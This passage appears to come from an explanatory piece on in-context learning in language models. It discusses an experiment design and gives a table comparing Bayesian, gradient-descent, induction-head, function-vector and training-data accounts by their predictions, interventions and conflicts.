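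A chatbot's answer to this one prompt would not show which account is right. Someone who believes in the Bayesian account could add a third task, "repeat the earlier pair", and say the account predicts 7. The model might also contain heads that favour 6 and heads that favour 7, with its answer depending on which are stronger. A better experiment would fix the list of candidate tasks beforehand, use many such prompts, and remove each kind of head in turn. If removing the induction heads changed the answer from 7 to 6, copying would explain the original answer, but the model would also have been inferring the task.

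| Account | What it predicts | Supporting intervention | What it omits | Where it conflicts with another account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference over tasks | Pairs that separate the candidate tasks change the answer most | Changing the number of training tasks changes which prior a model's answers fit | How the network computes the answer; why order matters, in the simple version | Answers 6 to the prompt with a mistake, where copying gives 7 |
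| Gradient descent | One step leaves the answer short, and larger inputs cause overshooting | Averaging trained and hand-built weights leaves a single layer's performance unchanged | Tasks that are not line-fitting; most of what text-trained models do | Answers 9.8 to the original prompt, where least squares gives 14 |
| Induction heads | A repeated token is followed by whatever followed it before | Removing them reduces the advantage of later tokens in long texts | Inputs that have not appeared before, such as 7 | In larger models, removing them barely affects accuracy on tasks taught by examples, contrary to the broad claim for them |
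| Function-vector heads | Adding the average signal for a task restores it when the examples are shuffled | Removing them greatly reduces accuracy on tasks taught by examples | How the signal forms and how later layers use it | Compete with induction heads as the main cause of that accuracy |
| Training | Bursty data favour learning from context, and more training tasks delay memorising | Changing the training data changes which strategy a small model learns | What happens inside the network on a particular prompt | A memorising model answers 14 to the tripling prompt, where a generalising one answers about 21 |
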